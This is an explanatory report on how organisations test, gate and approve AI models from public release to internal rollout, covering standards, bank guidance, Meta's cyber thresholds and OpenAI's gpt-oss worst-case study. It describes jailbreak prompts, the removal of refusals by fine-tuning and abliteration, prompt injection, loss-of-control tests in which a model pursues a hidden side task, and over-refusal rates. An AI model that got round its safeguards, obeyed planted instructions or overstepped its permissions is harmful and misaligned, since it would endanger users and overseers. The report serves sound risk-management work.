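# Testing, controls and approval for an AI model at each stage, from public base model to internal rollout

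## Models, stages and approvals: the basic terms

Organisations test, restrict and approve AI models at several points between training and everyday use. A company that trains a model tests it before its own engineers rely on it, and again before releasing it to outsiders. A bank or hospital that adopts the finished model usually tries it with a few staff before giving it to everyone. The people who write rules for these checks don't all use terms the same way. "Base model" and "internal deployment" each have two common meanings, and a rule written for one meaning may not cover the other.

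### Models and systems

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as a paragraph or a program. Developers of language models usually set those numbers in two rounds of training. In the first round, they train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. This produces a *pretrained model*, which continues documents. Given the line "How do I sort a list in Python?", it may produce an answer or three more similar questions, because web pages full of questions are common. In the second round, developers train the model on examples and ratings of useful answers, and usually train it to refuse some requests. This produces a *model trained to follow instructions*, the kind used in chatbots and coding assistants.

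Machine-learning engineers normally use "base model" to mean the pretrained network, but policy documents often use it more broadly. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, addresses its guidelines to providers of "base models and their interactive interfaces", and its examples include Claude and ChatGPT, which follow instructions. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI from the two international standards bodies, uses "foundation model" for much the same thing, defining it as a model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks.

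From here on, this report uses *public base model* in the wider sense of a general-purpose model that outsiders can obtain, as weights or through an online interface, and build on. It may or may not follow instructions. *Pretrained model* always means the network before its second round of training. Confusing the two leads testers to look for refusals in a network that hasn't been trained to refuse.

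Some public base models have *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer cannot withdraw the weights after release. The Partnership on AI notes that developers also "will in effect be unable to decommission" whatever others build with them.

A *system* is one or more models together with the software, data, tools, filters and permissions around them, and it is what people actually use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An *agent* is a system that acts by itself to pursue a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST,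 the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools.

The same coding model can run in an editor plug-in that suggests one line and waits, or in an agent with a terminal, the company's whole code repository and permission to merge its own changes. The weights are identical, so the agent's owner learns rather little from testing the model alone. A system's sophistication is also a poor guide to its risk. In a framework for its examiners, the US bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), points out that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

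In the title of the three agencies' document, as in other recent federal documents, "super intelligence" includes ordinary AI systems. Elsewhere it typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and federal agencies have begun to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. Usage is still unsettled. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were keeping "AI", and NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page, which dates from 2017, has the new heading above a link to an "AI Risk Management Framework".

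### One coding model, two routes

The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model. An *adopter* is an organisation that uses a model someone else has trained, such as an insurer that uses another company's coding model.

The developer first puts the model through the two rounds of training. Its staff test the model at intervals during training and more thoroughly at the end. The developer's engineers then start using the model, often well before the public hears of it, perhaps to work on the code that will train its successor. Finally, the developer releases the model through a paid interface or as open weights.

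The adopter's route starts about where the developer's ends. The insurer compares several models, reads what their developers have published about them, runs some tests on its own kind of code and selects one. It then runs a *limited pilot*, which is real use with limits set in advance on users, time, data, permissions and the decisions the model may affect. For example, forty programmers might use the model for eight weeks on a repository without customer data, with no right to merge anything. If the pilot goes well, the insurer rolls the model out until it reaches *broad internal deployment*, which is routine use by much of the organisation's staff or automated systems.

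Both companies will use the term "internal deployment", but they will mean different things by it. The developer usually means using a model that has not yet been released outside the company, so it knows about the model's behaviour only from its own tests and the few outsiders it has given access. For the insurer, the term means that the model's users are inside the company. The public may have had the same model for months, and the insurer can learn from other people's bad experiences with it, but it cannot see how the model was made. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of tasks and roles, warns that third-party technology may be "complex or opaque" and that the supplier's risk tolerance may not match the buyer's.

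Existing classifications poorly describe a developer's internal use of its own models. The Partnership on AI sorts releases into four types, and the one closest to internal use, "closed development", covers models with highly limited access for internal evaluation or restricted outside testing. That description does not include engineers who use an unreleased model all day for their work.

A company can also be both developer and adopter. An insurer that trains the model further on its own code becomes partly a developer and has to test whatever that training changed. A frontier company that buys a rival's coding tool is an adopter of that tool.

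### Testing, safeguards, approvals and gates

*Testing* means observing a model or system under chosen conditions to gather evidence about what it does. For example, the insurer's security team might give its coding agent 500 trial tasks and check whether any password appears in the output. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers risk, such as a filter that strips passwords from the output, refusal training, permission limits or monitoring. The head of engineering gives *approval* by deciding, after reading the test results, that the forty programmers may start using the agent. A *gate* is a point in a model's life that it may not pass until stated evidence exists and a named person or body has approved. In this example, no programmer may start until the test results exist and the head of engineering has approved.

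Testing shows, imperfectly, whether a safeguard works or is needed, but it does not make a system safer by itself. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 5338, describes the decisions of machine-learning systems as inherently probabilistic, which limits what formal tests of correctness can guarantee. NIST uses the abbreviation TEVV for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. According to NIST, the people who verify and validate should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate, and TEVV continues throughout a system's life, starting with test planning at the design stage.

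"Audit" and "assurance" are often used in place of "testing". Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a check of a system's outcomes, done mostly after deployment to find compliance failures. They use "assurance" for work that also covers the processes behind those outcomes, continues throughout development and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other authors use "audit" for both.

At a gate, someone answerable for the decision uses evidence to decide whether a model may move to the next stage. An approval given without evidence is not a gate. Neither is a test score that releases a model automatically, because no one is answerable for the decision, or a review held a month after rollout, because the model is already in use. The idea has roots in official texts, though they mostly don't use the word "gate". NIST calls for a determination of whether a system achieves its stated objectives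 and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". ISO/IEC 5338 allows stages to have entry and exit criteria. Neither passage specifies who should decide.

### What kinds of document govern the stages

*Law* binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach. It can apply to adopters as well as developers. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a recent independent bias audit, no matter who built the tool.

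*Supervisory guidance* comes from an authority that oversees a particular industry, and its force is indirect. The OCC framework lists sixteen areas for bank examiners to review when a bank uses generative or agentic AI, from permitted use to internal audit. Its wording is tentative throughout; for example, control intensity "could increase" with the consequences of failure. It explicitly states that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI. However, examiners use the framework when they inspect a bank, so a bank that ignores it should expect questions.

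A *certifiable standard* sets requirements that an outside body can check. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers an organisation's management system for AI. A certificate therefore applies to how the organisation runs its policies and reviews, not to any one model. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to them. In the cover notice on their draft amendment, ISO and IEC raise the possibility that national regulations could do so. To conform to ISO/IEC 5338, an organisation must carry out every listed process or justify in writing why one is irrelevant.

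*Voluntary frameworks* have no such mechanism, so an organisation can follow only part of one without breaking any rule. The best known is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The Partnership on AI's guidance and the three agencies' key practices are also voluntary.

*Company policy* binds the company's own staff and sometimes its suppliers, by contract. The safety frameworks that frontier developers publish are company policies. Management can usually rewrite them, except where a law requires the company to follow what it has published. Most gates still get their detail from company policy, because the outside documents leave so much unspecified. Kim and colleagues class both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as tools that organisations use mainly to govern themselves.

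### How the frameworks divide a system's life

Four of these documents supply most of the vocabulary for stages. NIST's *Audience* (2023) sets out the NIST framework's life cycle, which adapts an earlier OECD scheme. The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC's *Information technology*), has its own list of stages, which ISO/IEC 5338 reuses as an example. World Of Taxonomy's *AI system lifecycle* summarises the relevant annex of ISO/IEC 42001.

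| Document | Edition | Division of the life cycle | Place of a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, January 2023; NIST is revising it | Plan and design; collect and process data; build and use model; verify and validate; deploy and use; operate and monitor | A task within "deploy and use" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022; catalogue lists the generative-AI amendment as unpublished, with a date of March 2027 | Inception; design and development; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation; retirement | No stage |
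| ISO/IEC 5338 | 2023, current | No prescribed cycle; processes from inception to retirement | No stage or process of that name |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Planning; design; development; deployment; operation; monitoring; maintenance; retirement | None in the summary |

None of the four lists treats a pilot as a separate stage. NIST comes closest. It lists piloting as a deployment task, alongside checking compatibility with older systems and managing organisational change. Under NIST's list, the insurer's eight-week pilot with forty programmers and its later rollout to everyone therefore both belong to deployment, while its choice of a model belongs to the earlier development stage. ISO/IEC 5338 advises suppliers to consider a proof of concept before deployment, but a proof of concept comes at the start of development and shows that something is worth building, which is less than a trial in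 real work shows.

Under ISO/IEC 5338, the stages can overlap, repeat or run in reverse, as when a team returns to design after poor verification results. Separate organisations can own different stages. This is normal for an adopter such as the insurer, which takes up a model after another company has completed most of the cycle. The standard also extends continuous validation, meaning tests after deployment, to models that no longer learn, because the data they receive in use can drift away from their training data.

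An organisation could therefore follow all four documents and go from verification to company-wide use in a single step. If it wants a gate between pilot and rollout, it has to write one into its own policy, with the kind of entry and exit criteria that ISO/IEC 5338 permits. A developer that wants a gate between its own staff using an unreleased model and releasing it to the public also has to write its own, because none of these lists separates the two.

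## Why the same model needs different controls at different stages

The weights of the insurer's coding model don't change between the pilot and the company-wide rollout, so it isn't obvious why the rollout should need more testing or a second approval. The usual argument for stricter controls at later stages has three premises:

1. The risk from a model depends on the model itself and on its *exposure*, which is how much harm the model could do where people use it, given who can reach it, what it can touch and whether anyone can undo its actions.
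2. Exposure grows from one stage to the next.
3. Controls should be in proportion to risk.

If all three premises are true, controls should increase from one stage to the next. The first has good support and the third is hard to dispute. The second is true for most adopters but not for developers, and a developer that relies on it may put its strictest controls in the wrong place.

### The model and its surroundings

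US banks have long used statistical models to price loans and detect fraud, and their regulators have had to decide how closely a bank should check each one. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation give their current answer in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2), issued on 17 April 2026.

The regulators separate a model's *inherent risk* from its *materiality*. Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Materiality has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure this, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects. Purpose is what the model is used for. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements generally counts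 as riskier than one that doesn't. The regulators' "exposure" is therefore narrower than the exposure in the first premise, which is closer to their "materiality".

Suppose two banks buy the same credit-scoring model, and one uses it to choose who gets a leaflet about a new card while the other uses it to approve mortgages. The inherent risk is the same at both banks, but the materiality is far greater at the second. The first bank may need to do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material, while the second should test it rigorously. A better model wouldn't remove this difference, because even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk when a bank misapplies it.

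SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks' use of models since 2011, but it offers limited support for rules about AI. It isn't enforceable, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", and expect each bank to set its own controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

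*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old framework suited language models badly but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. They have since filled part of the gap. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by July examiners were asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. The OCC's November framework for examiners applies similar reasoning to generative and agentic AI. A bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight. However, the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

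So the bank guidance supports the first premise for language models only by analogy. More direct evidence comes from Meta, which released its model Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026 both in its Meta AI assistant and through an API, an interface that other companies' software can call. API customers can write a *developer prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model complied with none of 80 requests for help with hacking. When testers added developer prompts that they had optimised to break down refusals, 5.7% of the attacks succeeded, or 2.8% with Meta's outer defences switched on. The weights were the same in both tests, but only API customers can mount the second kind of attack. Meta had tuned those prompts on earlier versions of the model, so an attacker who tuned them on the released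 version might well succeed more often.

In the same evaluation, Muse Spark 1.1 also refused 5.7% of harmless requests about computer security, compared with 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Controls should be proportionate because a company that applied its strictest filters everywhere would block legitimate work in places where the filters prevented very little harm.

### Where exposure grows and where it doesn't

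For an adopter, the second premise is usually right. Suppose the insurer's coding agent puts a password into its output once in every 10,000 tasks. In an eight-week pilot, 40 programmers each giving it 20 tasks a day will run 32,000 tasks and should expect about three leaks. At the same rate of use, 2,000 programmers would run 1.6 million tasks in eight weeks and should expect about 160 leaks.

Exposure can also grow faster than the number of users. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other regulators advise banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail together. A rollout makes this more likely. If claims, billing and fraud detection all run on one model, a single fault can affect all three at once. The American Banker article raises a related concern about chains of agents, where one agent's mistaken output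 becomes the next one's input.

Permissions usually expand as well. In the pilot, the agent can only propose changes, and a programmer reads each one. After the rollout, the insurer will be tempted to let the agent merge its own changes, because nobody will have time to read all 1.6 million.

Even for adopters, a later stage does not always carry more risk. A five-person pilot of an agent that pays claims could expose the insurer to more harm than giving 10,000 staff an assistant that only drafts emails. If the insurer requires a security review for every rollout but for no pilot, it will review the email assistant and not the claims agent.

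A developer usually uses a model internally before releasing it to the public. Publishing the model adds a huge number of users, but they have less access to the developer's own systems. Someone who downloads the weights can't reach the company's private code, its computing clusters or the weights of its next model, while the developer's engineers and the AI agents that work for them often can.

Safeguards may also be weaker inside the company. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its policy for managing catastrophic risks, mentions internal deployments alongside "other deployments with fewer mitigations applied". Meta expects catastrophic misuse in cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons to come mainly from releases to outsiders, but writes that loss of human control may be about equally likely in any type of deployment, including internal use. A small number of users does not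 guarantee low exposure either. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive after Muse Spark 1.1 compromised a real target during the company's own security tests.

Exposure also depends on whose systems and users are counted. While a public model is only in a supplier's catalogue, the insurer has no exposure to it through its own systems, because nobody there has connected it to anything, but the rest of the world may already have a great deal. The public stage is therefore the one with the least exposure for the adopter, although it is when the developer's model reaches the most people.

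The following table compares typical cases. "Planted instructions" are commands that an outsider hides in a web page or file, hoping the model will obey them. This attack is also called prompt injection.

| | Public base model | Limited pilot | Broad internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone | A few named staff | Much of the staff, plus automated systems |
| Permissions | None in the developer's systems; users connect the model to their own | Few, with limits set in advance | Often deep, such as code repositories, customer databases or payments |
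| Data | Whatever users supply | A chosen subset, often without customer records | Live company and customer data |
| Reversibility | Open weights: no recall. API: the developer can withdraw access | High, if staff check work before it takes effect | The organisation can switch the model off but may be unable to undo its actions |
| Safeguards | Open weights: users can remove them. API: refusals, filters and monitoring | Close human review and tight limits | Less review of each action; an unreleased model may have weaker filters than a public one |
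| Likely attackers | Anyone, including people who can retrain open weights | Outsiders with planted instructions; careless or hostile staff | The same, plus thieves who want data or unreleased weights; possibly the model itself |

No stage is the riskiest in every row of the table. To rank the stages on one scale, an organisation would have to decide how many extra users add as much risk as one extra permission, and that question has no general answer.

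The first and third premises still imply that controls should depend on exposure, but the controls will differ in kind as well as strictness. Open weights need demanding tests before release because the developer can't repair or withdraw downloaded copies. For an internal agent, the organisation needs narrow permissions, good logs and protection against planted instructions, all of which it can adjust later.

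The insurer can also partly choose the level of exposure. If a test result is worrying, it can improve the agent's safeguards or remove the agent's access to customer records. The bank regulators accept a similar trade when a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, and they suggest limiting the model's use.

### How Meta matches tests to deployment

The second version of Meta's framework, published on 7 April 2026, distinguishes five types of deployment. *Internal deployment* is for Meta's personnel only. In a *limited deployment*, Meta gives a finished model to a few vetted outsiders, and in a *controlled deployment* it gives a model to a small percentage of product users before a wider launch. Both resemble pilots, though Meta runs them as the developer. A *closed release* makes the model widely available in Meta's products without giving outsiders the weights, and an *open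 release* publishes the weights.

Testers use the word *elicitation* for the effort they make to bring out the most a model can do. For cybersecurity, Meta varies that effort with the planned deployment:

- For internal use and continued development, it tests the "base model", which here apparently means the model without extra software around it.
- For its own applications and its API, it also gives the model relevant tools and scaffolding.
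- For open weights, or an API that lets customers fine-tune the model, it does all of this and also fine-tunes the model itself, which means training it further to see how much more capability appears.

Meta similarly distinguishes between attackers when it tests safeguards. For a closed deployment, it assumes attackers can send requests through an API and use the best available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its refusal training. For open weights, it assumes they can also retrain the model. Refusal training that withstands every known jailbreak may do little to stop attackers who can retrain the model, because they can remove the refusals.

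This reasoning works well for outsiders, but oddly, it means that the people inside Meta with the most ways to strengthen the model may be using it after the lightest cyber test. Meta's engineers have tools and scaffolding, and some of them can fine-tune the model. On deliberate misuse, Meta could fairly reply that it knows who its employees are, can log what they do and has little reason to expect them to attack a power grid. That reply doesn't cover an agent that oversteps by itself, and a test of the model alone is poor evidence about an agent with a terminal and a network connection.

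Other parts of the framework narrow this gap. Meta tests separately for loss of control, including whether a model can pursue a competing side task without doing its main task any worse. It also promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and commits in general terms to evaluating models with the scaffolding and tools available in the proposed deployment. Applying that last commitment to its internal agents would resolve most of the objection.

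### Meta's cyber threshold

Meta's cyber assessment starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges. In each one, the model has to break into a single machine with minimal defences or solve a self-contained security puzzle, and it proves its success by finding a hidden string of text. Meta scores the results by *pass@10*, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model has the same chance *p* of solving a challenge on every attempt, then

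pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

A model can therefore reach a pass@10 of 75% on a challenge that it solves in only about 13% of attempts. Pass@10 suits a test for misuse, since an attacker often needs only one of ten attempts to work. It would be a bad way for the insurer to choose a coding agent, because the insurer's programmers need one that works nearly every time.

If a model scores below 75% in every category of simple challenge, without hints, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower" in that respect and requires no harder tests. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" for the planned deployment and won't go ahead with that deployment until it has finished the harder tests. (One sentence in the framework garbles the direction of this comparison, but the surrounding text makes it clear.)

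The harder tests include attacking a network of several machines with standard defences, and finding and exploiting serious flaws in real software. One of Meta's example criteria for a final "high" rating is that the model completes at least one realistic network attack from start to finish without setting off an alarm, scored by pass@10.

The rating applies to a model in a particular deployment, so the same model can have several ratings. Suppose a model scores 60% by itself, 78% with tools and 85% after fine-tuning. Meta could keep using it internally, but would have to wait for the harder tests before releasing it openly or through an API.

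Exposure makes the most difference for models rated "high", the level between "moderate or lower" and "critical". Meta considers a model that reaches only "moderate or lower" safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards against these catastrophic risks. It may deploy a "high" model once it has built and validated safeguards that bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". The 2025 version of the framework had stricter wording, with "Do not release" as the consequence of a high rating. A "critical" rating applies, among other cases, when continued development of the model could itself substantially contribute to a catastrophe, so even the exposure from a few researchers may be too much.

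Muse Spark 1.1 went through this process before its July release. For the simple stage, Meta used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, and the model's pass@10 was 97.0%. Its predecessor had scored 79.0%, also above the threshold. In the harder tests, Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of ten multi-machine attack scenarios, succeeding in only one of 20 attempts. Given 869 known software flaws and two hours for each, it produced working attacks for five. One success in 20 attempts is hard to judge by a criterion based on ten attempts, and Meta concluded only that it couldn't rule out a "high" rating before safeguards. With the safeguards in place, Meta rated the residual risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

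The 75% threshold no longer separates the strongest models. In Meta's comparison, GPT-5.5 solved all of Cybench on single attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95%, so models at this level would go straight on to the harder tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards cyber thresholds as inherently difficult to set, partly because capabilities that are advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. Defenders need the same skills to find and patch flaws that attackers need to find them.

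Each of Meta's published ratings applies to a specific deployment. Meta judged the residual risks of the original Muse Spark acceptable for deployment within Meta AI (*Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*) and attached the same condition to a later variant (*Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*). For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta centred its assessment on the API, where customers have the most freedom, and treated the result as an upper bound on the added risk across its products. That is a sensible shortcut for products, but it doesn't bound the risk from use by Meta's own engineers, whose agents may have permissions that no API customer gets.

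## The public base model: tests before release and before adoption

The developer decides whether to publish its model, and each adopter later decides whether to use it. The developer has to consider everyone who might get hold of the model, while the insurer mostly has to consider its own use.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt NIST's framework to general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, usually called the Berkeley profile. They suggest that an organisation should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. On this principle, the developer should find out how dangerous the model could become, because it has the training data and computing power and can choose not to publish the model. The insurer should find out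 how well the model handles insurance software.

### What the developer tests for

Developers of a general model don't know who will use it or why, so they have to test what it could do for any user, including misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a model has a known purpose, such as reading number plates, its developers can test it for that purpose.

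Testers count refusals to measure whether a model *will* help with a harmful request, which is different from whether it *could*. Refusals are useful evidence for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer still controls them and can fix mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads at over three million a month.

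With open weights, a user can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune away its refusals. Another technique, abliteration, identifies the internal activity associated with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this. However, they don't need the skill if someone else has already published a modified copy.

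A developer that plans to publish weights should test a version of the model retrained as a hostile user might retrain it. Meta's framework requires this for cybersecurity. For specialised open models, such as music generators, the Partnership on AI recommends fine-tuning the model to try to defeat its safety features, but doesn't list this as a minimum practice.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

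They first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

The team then trained two specialised versions. The biology version learned to use a web browser while answering expert questions, and practised on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The cyber version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The team held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

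Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 to judge absolute danger, because OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High". In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to judge how much danger gpt-oss would add beyond models that anyone could already download.

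The biology training made a large difference. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the model OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. A developer that had only counted refusals would have missed this ability. The retrained model still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

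The cyber training hardly helped. The improvement on professional challenges was within the margin of error, every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from the models' general weaknesses as agents, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area even after this training. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited METR to suggestions that the company could carry out within 14 business days, so the review improved the study but wasn't an independent verdict on the release.

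Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They also used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. I think the second problem matters more, because it could hide the fact that a model has crossed the threshold.

Asking only how much one release adds can also hide a large increase over many releases. Suppose each new open model scores three points above the best earlier one. No single release looks significant, but ten of them add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

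### What later work found

The reassuring cyber result was out of date within a year. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

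Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June, on three new networks with stronger defences. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) made a broader comparison and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

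Researchers have looked for safeguards that survive retraining. An attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and still works well, so a defence can try to prevent the compliance or to ruin the model's general abilities when someone retrains it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode when the attacker keeps training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the process laborious.

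A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, in one case using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Filtering didn't visibly work for gpt-oss, although OpenAI had only halved the amount of some biology data. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

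Moonshot has since provided some evidence on that question. It removed security-related data from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). So about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained without the security data, presumably because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at exploiting programs. The 90.5% is also a rough guide to what an attacker might recover by retraining the released model, though few attackers have Moonshot's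 data.

Moonshot justified the release by stating that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check a comparison based on an internal test. AISI's later result is roughly consistent with Moonshot's statement. A deeper weakness of the comparison is that an equally capable open model can add a lot of risk even if it comes months later. The company behind a closed model can filter requests and ban users, whereas an open model gives an attacker the same skills without those obstacles.

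### Staged release

OpenAI popularised staged release with GPT-2 in February 2019. It announced the model but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it worried about fake news and other misuse. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

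Developers now usually stage a release by gradually widening access to a model, rather than by releasing progressively larger versions. Barrett and colleagues advise developers that intend to publish a model's weights to offer restricted access first, and to publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm. During that time, developers can watch how people use the model and can still withdraw it.

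In 2026 some developers of open models follow the form of this advice, but on a very short schedule. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it promised on the Kimi blog to release the weights by 4 November, so it set the date before it could have learned anything from public use. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June, and CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July, three weeks after the model became available to download.

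Eleven or twelve days is too short for thorough outside testing. AISI and CAISI published their preliminary findings on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of the weights, but they could run only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. AISI intended to run its fuller comparison once the weights were public, too late for the results to affect the release.

A longer hosted period would delay the benefits of open weights, which let companies keep their data on their own servers and let independent researchers examine a model closely. Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders check old code for flaws. Developers also can't learn from a hosted period what happens when someone retrains the model, unless the service allows fine-tuning. A developer that stages its release therefore still needs a worst-case study like OpenAI's.

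### The adopter's intake checks

OpenAI notes in its gpt-oss documentation that other organisations will decide for themselves how to keep systems built on the models safe. If the insurer wants to run an open-weight coding model on its own servers, it should make six checks before any programmer uses the model for real work.

The insurer first checks where the files came from and whether anyone has altered them. It downloads a specific version from the developer's own account on a site such as Hugging Face and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. If the hash matches the one the developer published, the files are the same. A digital signature would also show who published them, but Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) note in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that no signing standard is in wide use.

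Many people redistribute popular models in *quantised* form, with the weights rounded to save memory. Batzolis and colleagues warn that a model can appear harmless at full precision but behave differently once quantised. The insurer should use the developer's own quantised version or make one itself. It should also turn off automatic updates, which can deliver malicious files through a trusted channel.

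Next, a lawyer reads the licence, ideally before engineers spend weeks on testing. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Meta's terms for Llama 4 do not give companies based in the European Union the right to use it, although anyone can find the weights online.

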